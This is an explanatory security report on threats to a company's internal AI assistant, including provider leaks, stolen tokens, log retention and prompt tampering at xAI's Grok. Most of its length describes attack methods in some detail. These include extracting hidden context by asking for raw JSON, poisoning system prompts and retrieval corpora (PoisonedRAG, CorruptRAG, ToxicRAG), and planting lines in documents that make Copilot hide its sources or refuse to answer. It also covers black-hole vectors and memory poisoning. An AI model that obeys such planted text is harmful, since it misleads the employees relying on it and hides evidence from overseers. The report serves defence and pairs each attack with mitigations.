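A leak at the provider would expose more per request from an internal assistant than from a public chatbot, because an intruder would see excerpts from restricted documents without passing the permission filter. Retention settings would not prevent this if the intruder could watch requests as they ran. NEAR AI acknowledges in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an attacker on one of its servers could have observed requests in progress on 8 November, including some in its confidential mode.

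### Stolen logins

An attacker can also read stored conversations by signing in as an employee. Infostealers are malicious programs that copy passwords and session tokens from infected computers, which criminals then trade in collections called logs. Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой* that SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, examined more than a million such records connected with AI services and found over 80,000 corporate domains in them.

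SOCRadar then looked more closely at 482 large companies and found 5,434 records tied to about 1,500 work email addresses. Of these companies, 295 had appeared in the collections within the previous 90 days. About 90% of the records involved OpenAI's services. SOCRadar attributes this to how many people use them and to employees opening work accounts without their employer's approval, not to a flaw in ChatGPT.

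The figures do not give a rate of infection, because the 80,000 domains are not a count of confirmed break-ins and the 482 companies are not a representative sample. They also mostly concern public services. An internal assistant behind the company's own login is better protected against a stolen password, especially if the login requires a second factor. A stolen session token, like the login tokens in Bain's activity log, can bypass both the password and the second factor, and changing the password does not always cancel it. The thief can read the employee's chat history and ask new questions with the employee's permissions. Shorter sessions reduce the time the thief has to use a token, but the company also has to clean the infected computer, or the malware will steal the next token.

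### Deleting logs and investigating attacks

A company that deletes conversations quickly exposes fewer of them in a breach, but it may also destroy the evidence it needs after an attack. Suppose the insurer discovers in December that the assistant has been telling officers since September that burst geysers are not covered. Its investigators need to know which chunk or instruction caused the error and which customers were wrongly refused. If the logs go back only 30 days, the investigators cannot use them to identify the September cases.

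The provider breaches created the same problem. Together AI disclosed its leak on 21 November, 130 to 150 days after the four main days on which it had collected samples. A customer with a 90-day limit would no longer have had its own copies of those requests to check for passwords. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to check their prompts and outputs for exposed secrets, which they could do only if they had kept those records.

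Audit logs can be incomplete. In August 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, disclosed a gap in the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot. When Copilot summarised a file, the log normally recorded that it had opened the file for that user. Korman found that if the user asked for a summary without a link to the file, Copilot supplied it but the log had no record of the file. An employee preparing to leave could have gone through confidential files this way without an investigator seeing anything unusual in the log.

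Korman reported the problem in July, and Microsoft fixed it in August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one step below its highest category, and told him it would not issue a public vulnerability number or notify customers. That decision is hard to defend for a fault in an audit log. A missing entry from before the fix does not prove that nobody read the file, but customers who did not read Korman's post had no reason to doubt their older records.

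The fault suggests that Copilot's file record depended in some way on the links it displayed. In a safer design, the search service would record each chunk on release, before the model writes anything, so that the wording of the request cannot affect the entry.

### Comparing the remedies

Short retention mainly protects conversations that predate an intrusion. If a company keeps conversations for R days and an intruder copies them unnoticed for T days, the intruder obtains about R + T days of conversations. For a 90-day intrusion, cutting retention from two years to 30 days reduces the loss from 820 days to 120, or by 85%. Cutting retention from 30 days to zero reduces the loss by only another 30 days, because the intruder still copies new conversations as they arrive. A limit of a few weeks therefore gives most of the benefit, provided it also applies to tracing tools and backups.

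Redaction removes sensitive details before storage. Software can reliably recognise an AWS key or a card number by its format, but it is likely to miss a sentence hinting that a colleague is under investigation. If the application redacts only what it saves, the provider still receives the original, so McDaniel recommends blocking secrets on the employee's computer. His employer, GitGuardian, sells a tool that does this, but the reasoning is sound.

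Investigators may still need to connect records about the same claim, so the software can replace each claim number with a code that is always the same for that claim. An ordinary hash, a fixed scrambling function that anyone can run, would be too weak. An attacker could hash all 10,000 four-digit numbers in a fraction of a second and look up the matches. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key is stored apart from the records.

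With per-user encryption, the application encrypts each employee's conversations under a separate key and stores the keys outside the database. Anyone who copies the conversations from the database gets unreadable text, which would have limited the damage from a database injection like the one at McKinsey. Destroying an employee's key also makes their conversations unreadable in every backup. But the application has to decrypt a chat to display it, so an attacker who controls the application can request the keys. Investigators also can't search everyone's chats for a suspicious phrase unless they can obtain many keys at once, and that access needs protection too.

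A separate security log resolves much of the conflict over deletion. For each request, it records the time, the user, the system prompt version and the identifiers of the retrieved chunks, but not the conversation itself. The company can keep this log for a year or more and delete the conversations after 30 days. If it also keeps old versions of its documents, investigators can work out which document text the model received for a past request. They cannot recover what an employee pasted into a deleted conversation, so the company should suspend deletion as soon as it suspects an attack.

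The security log belongs in a separate system, where the assistant's administrators can add entries but not alter them. Read access to the log also needs to be restricted, because a list of the files an employee consulted can reveal nearly as much as the employee's questions. Security logs also tend to collect material that nobody meant to keep, such as MiniMax's links and the two customers' API keys that NEAR AI found exposed in its logs.

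Someone still has to be able to read the conversations. A company can require a case number and a second person's approval for any search across employees, and record each search where the searcher cannot edit it. These controls restrain a curious administrator and take little effort, but they do nothing against an intruder who reaches the database directly. To detect such an intruder, the company can borrow Dragos's method and place a decoy key in an invented conversation. No legitimate user has a reason to try the key, so any attempt is a strong sign that someone has read the stored conversations.

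## What can someone do who can read or rewrite the system prompt?

A system prompt is usually a few pages of text that developers edit now and then. Someone who reads it learns how the company has set up its assistant, and someone who can rewrite it can change how the assistant answers every employee.

### What a leaked prompt gives away

The system prompt of the insurer's assistant might say that officers can approve claims of up to $5,000 without a manager. It might also name the tools the model can use, give the internal address of the claims system and forbid any discussion of fraud investigations. A dishonest claimant who learned the limit would ask for $4,900. An intruder could use the tool names and the address to decide what to attack next. OWASP gives the example of a prompt that mentions the type of database behind a tool, which could lead an attacker to try SQL injection. A password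 in the prompt is the worst case, because the attacker can use it without going through the assistant.

The system prompt is hard to keep secret because the model needs it to answer, and any user can try to make the model repeat it. OWASP notes that attackers can also work out many of the rules without seeing the text. For example, if an assistant answers questions about claims but refuses those that mention fraud, a user can probably infer that the prompt restricts that topic.

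A prompt is also a poor place to enforce access rules, such as one that only managers may see claims above $50,000, because models make mistakes in applying them. OWASP recommends leaving these decisions to ordinary software. It also recommends separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access, each with only the access its task requires.

A company should write its system prompt so that publishing it would do little harm. Other leaks can still do harm, because the model also receives text from tools and documents.

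### Leaking data by asking for a different format

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a test by the security company Quarkslab of a customer's support assistant, which was not yet in production. The testers made more than 200 attempts to extract information. The first 129 asked the assistant about itself, and all of them failed. Some hid the request inside a legitimate question, and others included fake debugging output.

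The testers then stopped asking for information about the assistant and asked for answers in a particular format. Attempt 130 failed, but attempt 131 produced a leak. By the end, the assistant had disclosed its router (the component that assigns each question to an agent), its agents, its tools and the arguments they received, and the output of its safety classifier. It had also disclosed internal procedures written for support staff, but not its system prompt.

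An invented record from a claims tool shows how this works:

`{"claim": 4471, "status": "in review", "fraud_score": 0.82}`

If a customer asks about the claim normally, the model finds the relevant field and replies that the claim is in review. If the customer asks for the raw JSON, the model may copy the whole record, including the fraud score. The request is about a claim, so a rule against discussing the assistant's workings does not clearly apply. In the laboratory copy that Quarkslab built to demonstrate the attack, the server passed the model's output to the user unchanged.

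El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. A program between the model and the user can block any answer that contains internal field names or file paths, however the user phrased the request. If "never output JSON" were added to the prompt, the model could misapply that rule too.

If the claims tool removes the fraud score before the model sees the record, the model cannot output the score in any format. This is safer than filtering the output, because a filter might recognise `fraud_score` in JSON but miss the same number in a French sentence. Filtering is still necessary for information that the model needs but the user should not see.

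The exercise covered one assistant. The published demonstrations come from the laboratory copy, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini because Quarkslab did not know which model the customer used. These demonstrations explain the mechanism but do not show how often it would work elsewhere. The leak fits OWASP's new category of Hidden Context Exposure.

### One row, every user

Many applications store the system prompt as a row in a database table so that administrators can edit it without releasing new software. The application puts this text at the start of each request. If someone changes the row, the model receives the new instructions with every later question, apart from any delay while servers hold the old text in memory. A planted document affects only employees whose questions retrieve it.

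Lilli had dozens of prompt and model configurations, so changing one row might not have affected everyone who used it. But a single SQL command can change every row in a table.

According to CodeWall, an attacker with write access to Lilli's prompts could have slanted its advice, placed confidential data in its answers, removed its safeguards, and gone unnoticed. CodeWall tested none of these on Lilli. Researchers have tested the first, slanting advice, on other systems.

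### Slanted advice

*System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) reports experiments with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1. The models had to judge the emotion in a sentence, recognise spam, find vulnerabilities in code, solve logic problems and say which of two decimal numbers was larger. The researchers altered the system prompt in three ways:

- They added a false instruction, such as a statement that the code contained no vulnerabilities. This was highly effective with every model and task, and models stopped reporting flaws that they had found before the change.
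- They added examples with wrong answers. These worked mainly on questions that resembled the examples, and worked better in long conversations, where earlier exchanges reinforced them.
- They added examples with correct answers but faulty reasoning. One compared 10.22 with 10.11 by treating the decimals as whole numbers, so that 22 beats 11. The same method makes 7.18 larger than 7.8, because 18 beats 8.

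The faulty reasoning was usually effective against GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, was less effective against the larger reasoning models, and had little effect on the smaller R1. The larger reasoning models sometimes detected that the examples conflicted with their own working and hesitated. Telling DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step did not protect it. On the decimal task, the attack failed only when the user spelled out the correct steps, which an employee who needs the assistant's help is unlikely to be able to do.

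The paper grades each attack as highly, partly or not effective and gives no success rates. In *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the effect. They had a small language model rewrite a misleading claim with invented statistics and case studies. They put the rewritten claim into an instruction telling the target model to use it only when a question touched on the subject. Another model scored each answer from 1 (contradicts the claim) to 10 (fully supports it).

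The test set contained 729 claims, including stereotypes and false statements about medicine, politics and brands. The brand claims are closest to what an attacker might want from a company's assistant, such as a preference for one supplier. For GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, average support for these claims rose from 2.1–3.6 to 8.7–9.5. The scores look reliable because 20 human raters agreed closely with the scoring model on a sample of 30 answers.

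Newer models resisted only partly. The researchers tested each on 33 claims, using two different models to do the rewriting:

| Target model | Average support, weaker rewriter | Average support, stronger rewriter | Answers scoring 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.15 | 8.42 | 23 and 27 of 33 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 7.00 | 8.49 | 22 and 28 of 33 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 8.85 | 9.27 | 29 and 30 of 33 |

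Nearly all the resistance came from a separate safety classifier that blocked some inputs before the model answered. When an input got past the classifier, the answer still supported the claim. Such classifiers screen for harmful content, so they probably wouldn't block an instruction to favour a certain supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

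In these main tests, Yang and colleagues put the planted text next to the user's question. They also tried putting it in the system prompt on three platforms that let the public build chatbots. It worked for all 20 claims on Poe and on OpenAI's GPT Store, and for 11 of the 20 on Character.AI, which limits prompt length. They chose claims that had already scored highly, so the success rate for an arbitrary claim would be lower.

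An employee would have trouble spotting the slant. In a sample of 20 topics, the models added supporting arguments of their own in 13 cases and attributed the claim to an outside source in one.

### Leaked data and missing safeguards

In CodeWall's second scenario, the attacker rewrites the prompt so that the model embeds confidential information in its answers, and consultants copy the text into a client report or an outside email. The attacker still has to see the report or email, so the method would suit a client or rival bidder better than a stranger.

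An attacker can also rewrite the prompt so that the chatbot asks users for information the company does not yet hold. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined four system prompts with three open models. One prompt was a default. The other three instructed the model to ask for personal details openly, to help first and then ask, or to ask while offering sympathy and reassurance.

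More than 90% of the people who used a malicious version of the chatbot disclosed personal data, compared with 24% of those who received a form asking for it. The open and help-first versions collected the most data, but participants found them intrusive and more often gave false answers. The sympathetic version collected less than those two but far more than the ordinary chatbot, and participants trusted it about as much as the ordinary one.

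These were paid volunteers talking to an unfamiliar chatbot. Employees may be less guarded, because it seems natural for a company's own assistant to ask which client a question concerns. Their replies would go into the conversation log, where an attacker with access to the same database could read them.

The third scenario is the removal of safeguards. CodeWall says a rewritten prompt could make the assistant ignore access controls. That is true if the prompt contains the access rules, but not if the search software enforces them through permission-aware retrieval. Even then, the attacker could delete the instruction to treat documents as untrusted, which would make instructions hidden in those documents more likely to work.

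### Does a changed prompt leave a trace?

CodeWall claims that modifying a prompt leaves no log trail. This is correct for security tools that watch files and processes, because updating a database row is a routine operation. Whether the database itself records the change depends on its settings.

Neither company has said which database Lilli used. PostgreSQL, for example, does not log successful updates by default, but an administrator can make it log every command that changes data. The administrator can also add a trigger, a small program that runs whenever a row changes and saves the old text, the new text, the time and the account responsible. Without either of these, investigators can still compare backups. If Sunday's copy has the old wording and Monday's has the new, the change happened between those two backups.

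PostgreSQL normally logs commands that fail. In an attack like the one on Lilli, the fifteen attempts that produced error messages could therefore leave more evidence than the successful update that followed. That evidence helps only if someone is watching for a sudden run of malformed commands.

An attacker who can write to the whole database can also delete a history table kept inside it, so change records should go to a separate system as they are made. The records may still not show who made a change, because if the application uses one database account for everything, an administrator's edit and an attacker's injection appear under the same name. Investigators can tell the two apart by comparing each update with a list of approved changes.

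CodeWall also says that prompts rarely have access controls, version history or integrity monitoring, but it offers no survey to support this. The best-documented case of unauthorised prompt changes happened at a company that had a review process.

### The changes to Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. In February 2025 it began blocking results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI attributed the change to an individual employee, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025).

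In May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. In one example from AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025), a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, and Grok answered briefly before moving on to South Africa.

xAI said that an unauthorised modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. As Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports, the company said that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* found the explanation short on details but took it as confirmation that someone had rewritten the system prompt.

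The company announced three measures, which IT-Online quotes. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. It would set up a team to respond around the clock to problems that its automated systems missed.

The second measure addresses the bypass most directly. Publication helps only if the model receives the published text. Someone who secretly edits the live prompt has no reason to update the public copy, and outsiders cannot compare the two.

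Review also has limits, because people can read an instruction and misjudge its effect. In July 2025, after another change to its prompt, Grok produced toxic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI then removed the directive. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and that the changes appeared to have encouraged the toxic output.

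The public noticed the May change within days because Grok posted its answers on X and the off-topic remarks were absurd. An internal assistant answers each employee privately. If it became slightly more likely to reject water damage claims, its answers would still be plausible, and each claims officer would see too few of them to notice the pattern.

### Managing prompts like code

Most of the methods software companies use to control changes to code also work for prompts. Developers keep the approved prompt in version control, which records who changed each line and when. A second person has to approve each change before an automated release system copies the prompt to the servers. The release system should enforce that approval itself, because the rule doesn't protect against an employee who can skip it by editing the live prompt.

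At run time, the assistant needs only to read the prompt. The company can include it in the application's files as a read-only copy, or store it in a table that the assistant's database account cannot change. An attacker who exploited an injection flaw in the search endpoint could then not alter the prompt without also gaining a more powerful account. Administrators can then no longer edit the prompt in a web page and see the effect at once. They will still want a fast way to change it in an emergency, which should alert a colleague whenever someone uses it.

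A hash check can detect changes that get past these barriers. A hash function turns a text of any length into a fixed-size number, and even a small edit almost always produces a different number. A toy version numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, multiplies each letter's number by its position in the text, adds the results, and keeps the remainder after division by 97.

Suppose the approved instruction for doubtful claims is the single word REFER, meaning that the officer should refer them to a specialist:

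(1 × 18) + (2 × 5) + (3 × 6) + (4 × 5) + (5 × 18) = 156, remainder 59

The release system saves 59 as the reference. An attacker then changes the row to REFUSE:

(1 × 18) + (2 × 5) + (3 × 6) + (4 × 21) + (5 × 19) + (6 × 5) = 255, remainder 61

When the application next loads the row, it calculates 61 instead of 59 and rejects the text. It should then raise an alarm and fall back on a read-only copy of the approved prompt. If it stopped working instead, anyone who could alter the row could shut down the assistant.

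The toy function has only 97 possible results, so an attacker could quickly find a harmful text that also gives 59. A standard function such as SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible results and is designed to make such a match infeasible to find.

Comparing the system prompt with a stored reference doesn't reveal tampering if the attacker can replace the reference too. The company must either keep the reference where the attacker cannot write or use a digital signature. With a signature, the release system signs the prompt with a private key, and the application verifies it with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures. The signature should cover the assistant's name and a version number as well as the text. Otherwise an attacker could substitute an old prompt, or one approved for another assistant, together with its valid signature.

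| Change | Reference hash in the same database | Reference hash stored elsewhere | Signature on text, assistant and version |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker rewrites only the prompt | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| An attacker rewrites everything in the database | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| An attacker restores an old prompt with its old hash or signature | Missed | Caught | Caught, if the application knows the current version |
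| An attacker changes a setting outside the protected text, such as the number of chunks retrieved | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| An attacker alters the program that makes the check | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| An authorised insider gets a harmful prompt approved | Missed | Missed | Missed |

If the application checks the prompt only when it starts but reads the row again for each request, it will miss any later change, so it should check the text on every load. The same signature should also cover routing rules and retrieval settings, since they too change the answers.

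A hash can't show whether an approved prompt is a good one. To check that, the company can keep a fixed set of test questions with known answers and run them after each change. It can also run them on a schedule to catch changes made by an attacker, who would not start the tests. Even a few ordinary questions would probably have exposed the May change to Grok's prompt, which affected answers on unrelated subjects.

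A careful attacker would limit the change to one subject. Yang and colleagues found that their planted instruction had little effect on a general knowledge test, because the model used the claim only when it was relevant. If a change affects 1% of subjects, the chance that n randomly chosen test questions include at least one on an affected subject is 1 − 0.99^n, or 39% for 50 questions and 95% for 300. An attacker who knows the questions can avoid them all, so the company should keep some secret and replace them regularly. It should also add questions on subjects where someone could profit from a slanted answer.

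Another option is to have a second model check the assistant's answers as it gives them. With a policy written for this attack, the best checker Yang and colleagues tried flagged 80.5% of the manipulated answers and 1.4% of the normal ones, at about a tenth of a cent per answer. Checking 500,000 answers a month would cost about $500 and produce some 7,000 false alarms. If the attacker had slanted one answer in a thousand, the checker would catch about 400 of the 500 slanted answers, and only one alarm in 18 would be genuine. The false-alarm rate might be lower in an office, since the researchers measured it on sensitive questions and most employees ask about more ordinary things. Even so, the company would do better to look for clusters of alarms on one subject than to investigate each alarm.

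## How does a planted document change the assistant's answers?

Few people can rewrite a system prompt, but anyone who can put text where a connector reads can add to the corpus.

### Who can add text

None of these routes requires a break-in:

| Source | Who can add text | What an attacker might add at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared drive | Employees with edit rights | A "revised" claims guideline in a team folder |
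| Wiki | Often every employee | One changed line on a page about water damage |
| Support tickets | Customers | A complaint that quotes an invented policy clause |
| Inbound mail | Anyone who knows the address | A message "confirming" new repair rates |
| Supplier documents | Suppliers and their staff | A price list that describes the supplier as already approved |
| Synced websites | The site's owner and, on open sites, any visitor | False building rules on a public reference page |

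In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) mention insiders, fake news sites and edits to Wikipedia as ways to plant documents. They cite a conservative estimate that attackers could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. That risk matters to a company that copies public reference pages into its corpus.

Permission-aware retrieval shows a planted text only to people allowed to read it, but the attacker often decides who has access. An employee can share a false guideline with the whole company. A customer's email normally reaches only the staff who can open the mailbox it was sent to, but they may be the people the customer wants to influence.

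### The two conditions

A planted text has to meet two conditions, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The search must return the text for the question the attacker has in mind, and the model must then give the answer the attacker wants. They express the attacker's aim as a success rate to maximise:

success rate = (1/M) × Σ 1[answer(Qᵢ) = Rᵢ]

Here M is the number of target questions, Qᵢ is one of them, and Rᵢ is the false answer the attacker wants for it. The model writes answer(Qᵢ) after reading the k best-matching chunks, some of which may be planted. The term 1[...] equals 1 if answer(Qᵢ) agrees with Rᵢ and 0 otherwise.

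The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, but a copy of the question contains no answer. PoisonedRAG therefore joins two parts, one for each condition:

1. The attacker asks a language model for a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer.
2. The attacker gives a model this passage as its only source and asks the target question. If the model doesn't give the false answer, the attacker requests a new passage. This took fewer than three attempts on average.
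3. The attacker puts the target question in front of the passage, which brings the whole text close to the question in the vector space.

In the insurance example, a text built this way would repeat the officer's question about the burst geyser and then state that the insurer had withdrawn the cover. If an attacker plants two such texts, D at (0.96, 0.28) and E at (0.936, 0.352), and the question is still (1, 0), then D scores 0.96 and E scores 0.936, ahead of A at 0.8 and B at 0.6. With k = 2, the search returns D and E, so the model does not receive the genuine chunks A and B, even though they are still in the store, unaltered.

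### Five texts among millions

Zou and colleagues tested the method on three public question sets: Natural Questions, with a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia texts; HotpotQA, with 5.2 million Wikipedia texts; and MS MARCO, with 8.8 million texts from the web. They chose 100 questions from each set, planted five texts per question and had the search return five chunks. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Across eight models, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%.

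Simpler texts did worse on Natural Questions, which shows why the attack needs both parts:

| Planted text | Planted share of retrieved chunks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question with an instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The false passage worked fairly often without the question added before it, and every time on HotpotQA. An employee who knows nothing about embeddings could therefore mislead colleagues by saving an ordinary false document, or by saving an outdated one by mistake.

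The size of the corpus gave little protection because the search ranks chunks only by similarity to the question, and almost all of the corpus's millions of texts were about something else. The number of retrieved chunks mattered more. With five planted texts and five retrieved chunks, the model received hardly any genuine evidence. When the search returned 50 chunks on HotpotQA, about a tenth of them planted, the attack's success rate fell to 41%.

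The attacker did not need to know which embedding model the system used. In a second version of the attack, software with full access to that model adjusted the wording of the first part to raise its similarity score. This version succeeded on 90% to 97% of questions with PaLM 2, about the same as the simple version, which copied the question. The simple version still succeeded on 79% to 93% of the target questions after GPT-4 had rephrased them, so the attacker did not need the user's exact wording either.

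The planted texts had almost no effect on answers about other subjects. For 1,000 other questions from Natural Questions, the search returned a planted text 0.3% of the time, and none of the answers changed. A company that runs test questions after changing a prompt would therefore probably miss the attack.

### Attacks with a single document

If the attacker plants only D, the search returns both D and the genuine chunk A, and the model reads two contradictory statements. The attacker can no longer outnumber the genuine chunks, so the planted text has to discredit them.

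*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a planted text that mentions the correct answer, calls it outdated and presents the false answer as the latest information. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but an employee can get it by asking the assistant. In one version, a language model rewrites the text as a more natural passage so that it also affects answers to related questions.

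Tests of the CorruptRAG attack used the same three question sets and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. With one planted text per question and five retrieved chunks, the attack succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions. The simple version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52% to 83% when limited to one text. CorruptRAG worked about as well when the search returned 30 chunks as when it returned five.

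A single planted text can change the answer partly because a question often retrieves little genuine evidence. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five retrieved texts supported the correct answer.

Presenting a false claim as an update should work well in company documents, because policies do change and an assistant that finds two versions of a claims guideline ought to follow the newer one. If a planted guideline says that a July revision removed cover for geysers, the assistant can be misled by following this sensible rule.

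*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a short story that acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it and names up to 15 authorities that supposedly endorse the new answer. With one such text per question, the attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS MARCO.

The first two results come from tiny corpora. The researchers added 100 planted texts to only 115 to 127 genuine passages for Natural Questions and another 100 to 200 genuine passages for HotpotQA, so planted texts made up nearly half of the first corpus and a third of the second. The MS MARCO test is more informative because its corpus had 9,139 genuine passages. The search returned a planted text for only 66% of questions, but the attack succeeded on about 62% of all questions, so a planted text nearly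 always worked when the search returned it. The four models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the attack might succeed less often on larger ones.

Once a planted text is among the retrieved chunks, its wording seems to matter more than its rank in the search results. On Natural Questions, a planted text ranked first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and 47% under ToxicRAG. But with one of the Llama models, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 32% of questions and ToxicRAG on 88%.

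### A false sales report in Copilot

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested planted documents on a commercial product, Copilot for Microsoft 365, with files in SharePoint. In their scenario, Eve, a saleswoman, wants her company to close its operations in a region where sales are rising. She cannot edit the genuine report, which her manager Alice wrote, so she writes a false one showing that sales are falling and shares it with the sales director, Bob.

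The false report was not enough by itself. When Bob asked about sales, Copilot gave both sets of figures with links to both reports, so he could see that one set had to be wrong.

Copilot gave only the false figures once the researchers added a sentence to Eve's report declaring that the report took precedence over all other documents. The sentence worked wherever in the report they placed it. The answer still linked to Eve's file, so they added a request not to cite it, supposedly for privacy reasons. Copilot then left out the link, and Bob could no longer see where the numbers came from.

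PoisonedRAG probably needed no such instructions for two reasons. Its five texts took up nearly all the available places, while Eve's single report appeared alongside a genuine one. Its experiments also prompted the model for a short, concise answer, which left little room to describe a disagreement, whereas Copilot wrote several paragraphs and cited its sources. An assistant that reports conflicts between documents is therefore harder to mislead with a false statement alone, although an added instruction can make it stop reporting them.

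Copilot continued to use the indexed copy for a time after the report was deleted, and gave Bob a link that no longer worked. Eve could therefore remove the evidence while Copilot was still using the false figures in its answers.

A false answer can also outlast the document it came from. If Bob copies Copilot's figures into a plan and saves it in SharePoint, the plan becomes another source for the same false numbers, and removing Eve's report would not correct it. The plan's author is a trusted director, and it contains none of the suspicious sentences.

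These demonstrations used the 2024 version of Copilot, and the same sentences may not work on the current one. They still show that an employee with ordinary sharing rights could influence the answers an executive received from a widely used product.

### Documents that only block an answer

Some attackers may want the assistant to withhold information, such as an employee who wants to keep colleagues from finding a complaints procedure. RoyChowdhury and colleagues achieved this by adding a statement to Eve's report that its contents were confidential and that nobody should share them. Copilot then refused to answer Bob's question, even though Alice's report was available to him.

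*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) describes a way to generate blocking documents automatically. One part of the document gets it retrieved, and another stops the model from answering. The second part starts as 50 exclamation marks. Software changes it over an average of 160 rounds, checking the assistant's replies and stopping early if one contains "I don't know". The researchers counted a question as blocked only if the system had answered it before they planted the document.

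The method requires seeing the assistant's replies, so it suits an employee better than an outsider who can only send in a document. The many test questions would also appear in the conversation log. A finished blocking document may attract less attention than one that produces a false answer, because operators often instruct assistants to say when they cannot find something. An employee who reads "I don't know" will probably assume the company has no document on the subject.

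### Vectors that match almost any question

The attacks so far target particular questions. The black-hole attack in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes planted chunks appear for a wide range of questions that the attacker does not know in advance. It relies on the geometry of vectors with many dimensions.

If a store holds the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each pair is at a right angle and so has a cosine similarity of 0. Their average, or centroid, is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which has a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, to each of them. If an attacker stores a vector at the centroid, it will be closer to each of the original vectors than they are to each other.

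Something similar happens with scattered data. If the vectors vary independently around their average with a total variance v, the squared distance between two of them averages 2v. The squared distance from one of n vectors to their centroid averages (1 − 1/n) × v, roughly half as much. With few dimensions, some stored vectors will lie much closer together than average, which removes the centroid's advantage. Li and colleagues prove that the advantage holds when the number of dimensions with substantial variation is large compared with the logarithm of the number of vectors, provided no single direction dominates.

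The advantage of planting a vector at the centroid shrinks as the store grows. If 100 stored vectors were at right angles to each other, the centroid's similarity to each would be only 1/√100, or 0.1. The attacker therefore sorts the stored vectors into thousands of small clusters and plants vectors near the centre of each.

In the main test, planted vectors equal to 1% of the store appeared in the top ten results for 90% to 94% of questions in HotpotQA, 70% to 80% in Natural Questions and 46% to 72% in MS MARCO, depending on the embedding model. HotpotQA's corpus has about 5.2 million texts, so an attacker would have to insert roughly 52,000 vectors to reach that 1%.

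The attacker also has to write vectors directly into the store. Eve could not do this by saving a report in SharePoint, because a connector imports the text and the company's own embedding model computes the vector. Someone who found an unprotected vector store could, and so could a supplier with write access.

A company might also import planted vectors itself, because some public datasets come with vectors already computed and anyone can upload an altered copy. When Li and colleagues added planted vectors to three such datasets, at least one appeared in the top ten results for 94% to 99% of questions. A company can avoid this by discarding the supplied vectors and computing its own.

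The attack also worked without access to the stored vectors. The researchers ran questions from other public datasets through the same embedding model, grouped the resulting vectors into clusters, and placed the planted vectors near the cluster centres. On 10 of 14 datasets, planted vectors made up more than 30% of the top ten search results. In the other four, questions and genuine documents had very similar embeddings, so the genuine documents were harder to outrank.

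Because the same planted chunk appears for many unrelated questions, it can rarely contain a convincing false answer to each. The attack seems better suited to spreading a link or making the assistant's answers worse overall. In a test with a more elaborate question-answering system, the score for correct answers fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, a harder set of questions.

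### Long-term memory as a small corpus

Some assistants save facts from conversations and load them in later sessions. This long-term memory is a small corpus that employees add to by telling the assistant things. An outsider may also be able to add to it through a document that an employee asks the assistant to read.

Suppose the insurance officer asks for a summary of a plumbing company's brochure, and the brochure contains an instruction to remember that company as the insurer's preferred plumber. If the assistant saves this, it may recommend the company weeks later, when the officer has forgotten the brochure. In 2026, Microsoft described this kind of abuse as recommendation poisoning. The attacker can also put the instruction in a web link that opens an assistant with a question already filled in, so one click submits it.

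The retrieval condition is easier to meet in memory than in a large corpus. A store with 40 saved facts may contain only one about plumbers, and some assistants load every saved fact into the prompt. The generation condition may also be easier to meet, because the saved sentence can look like something the officer said herself, especially if the assistant does not record that it came from a brochure.

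Xu and colleagues list three attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in the memory of AI agents, which can affect what an agent retrieves, plans or does in later sessions. A planted fact misleads one person if each employee has a separate memory, but if a team's agents learn from a common store, one employee's conversation can change the answers that colleagues receive.

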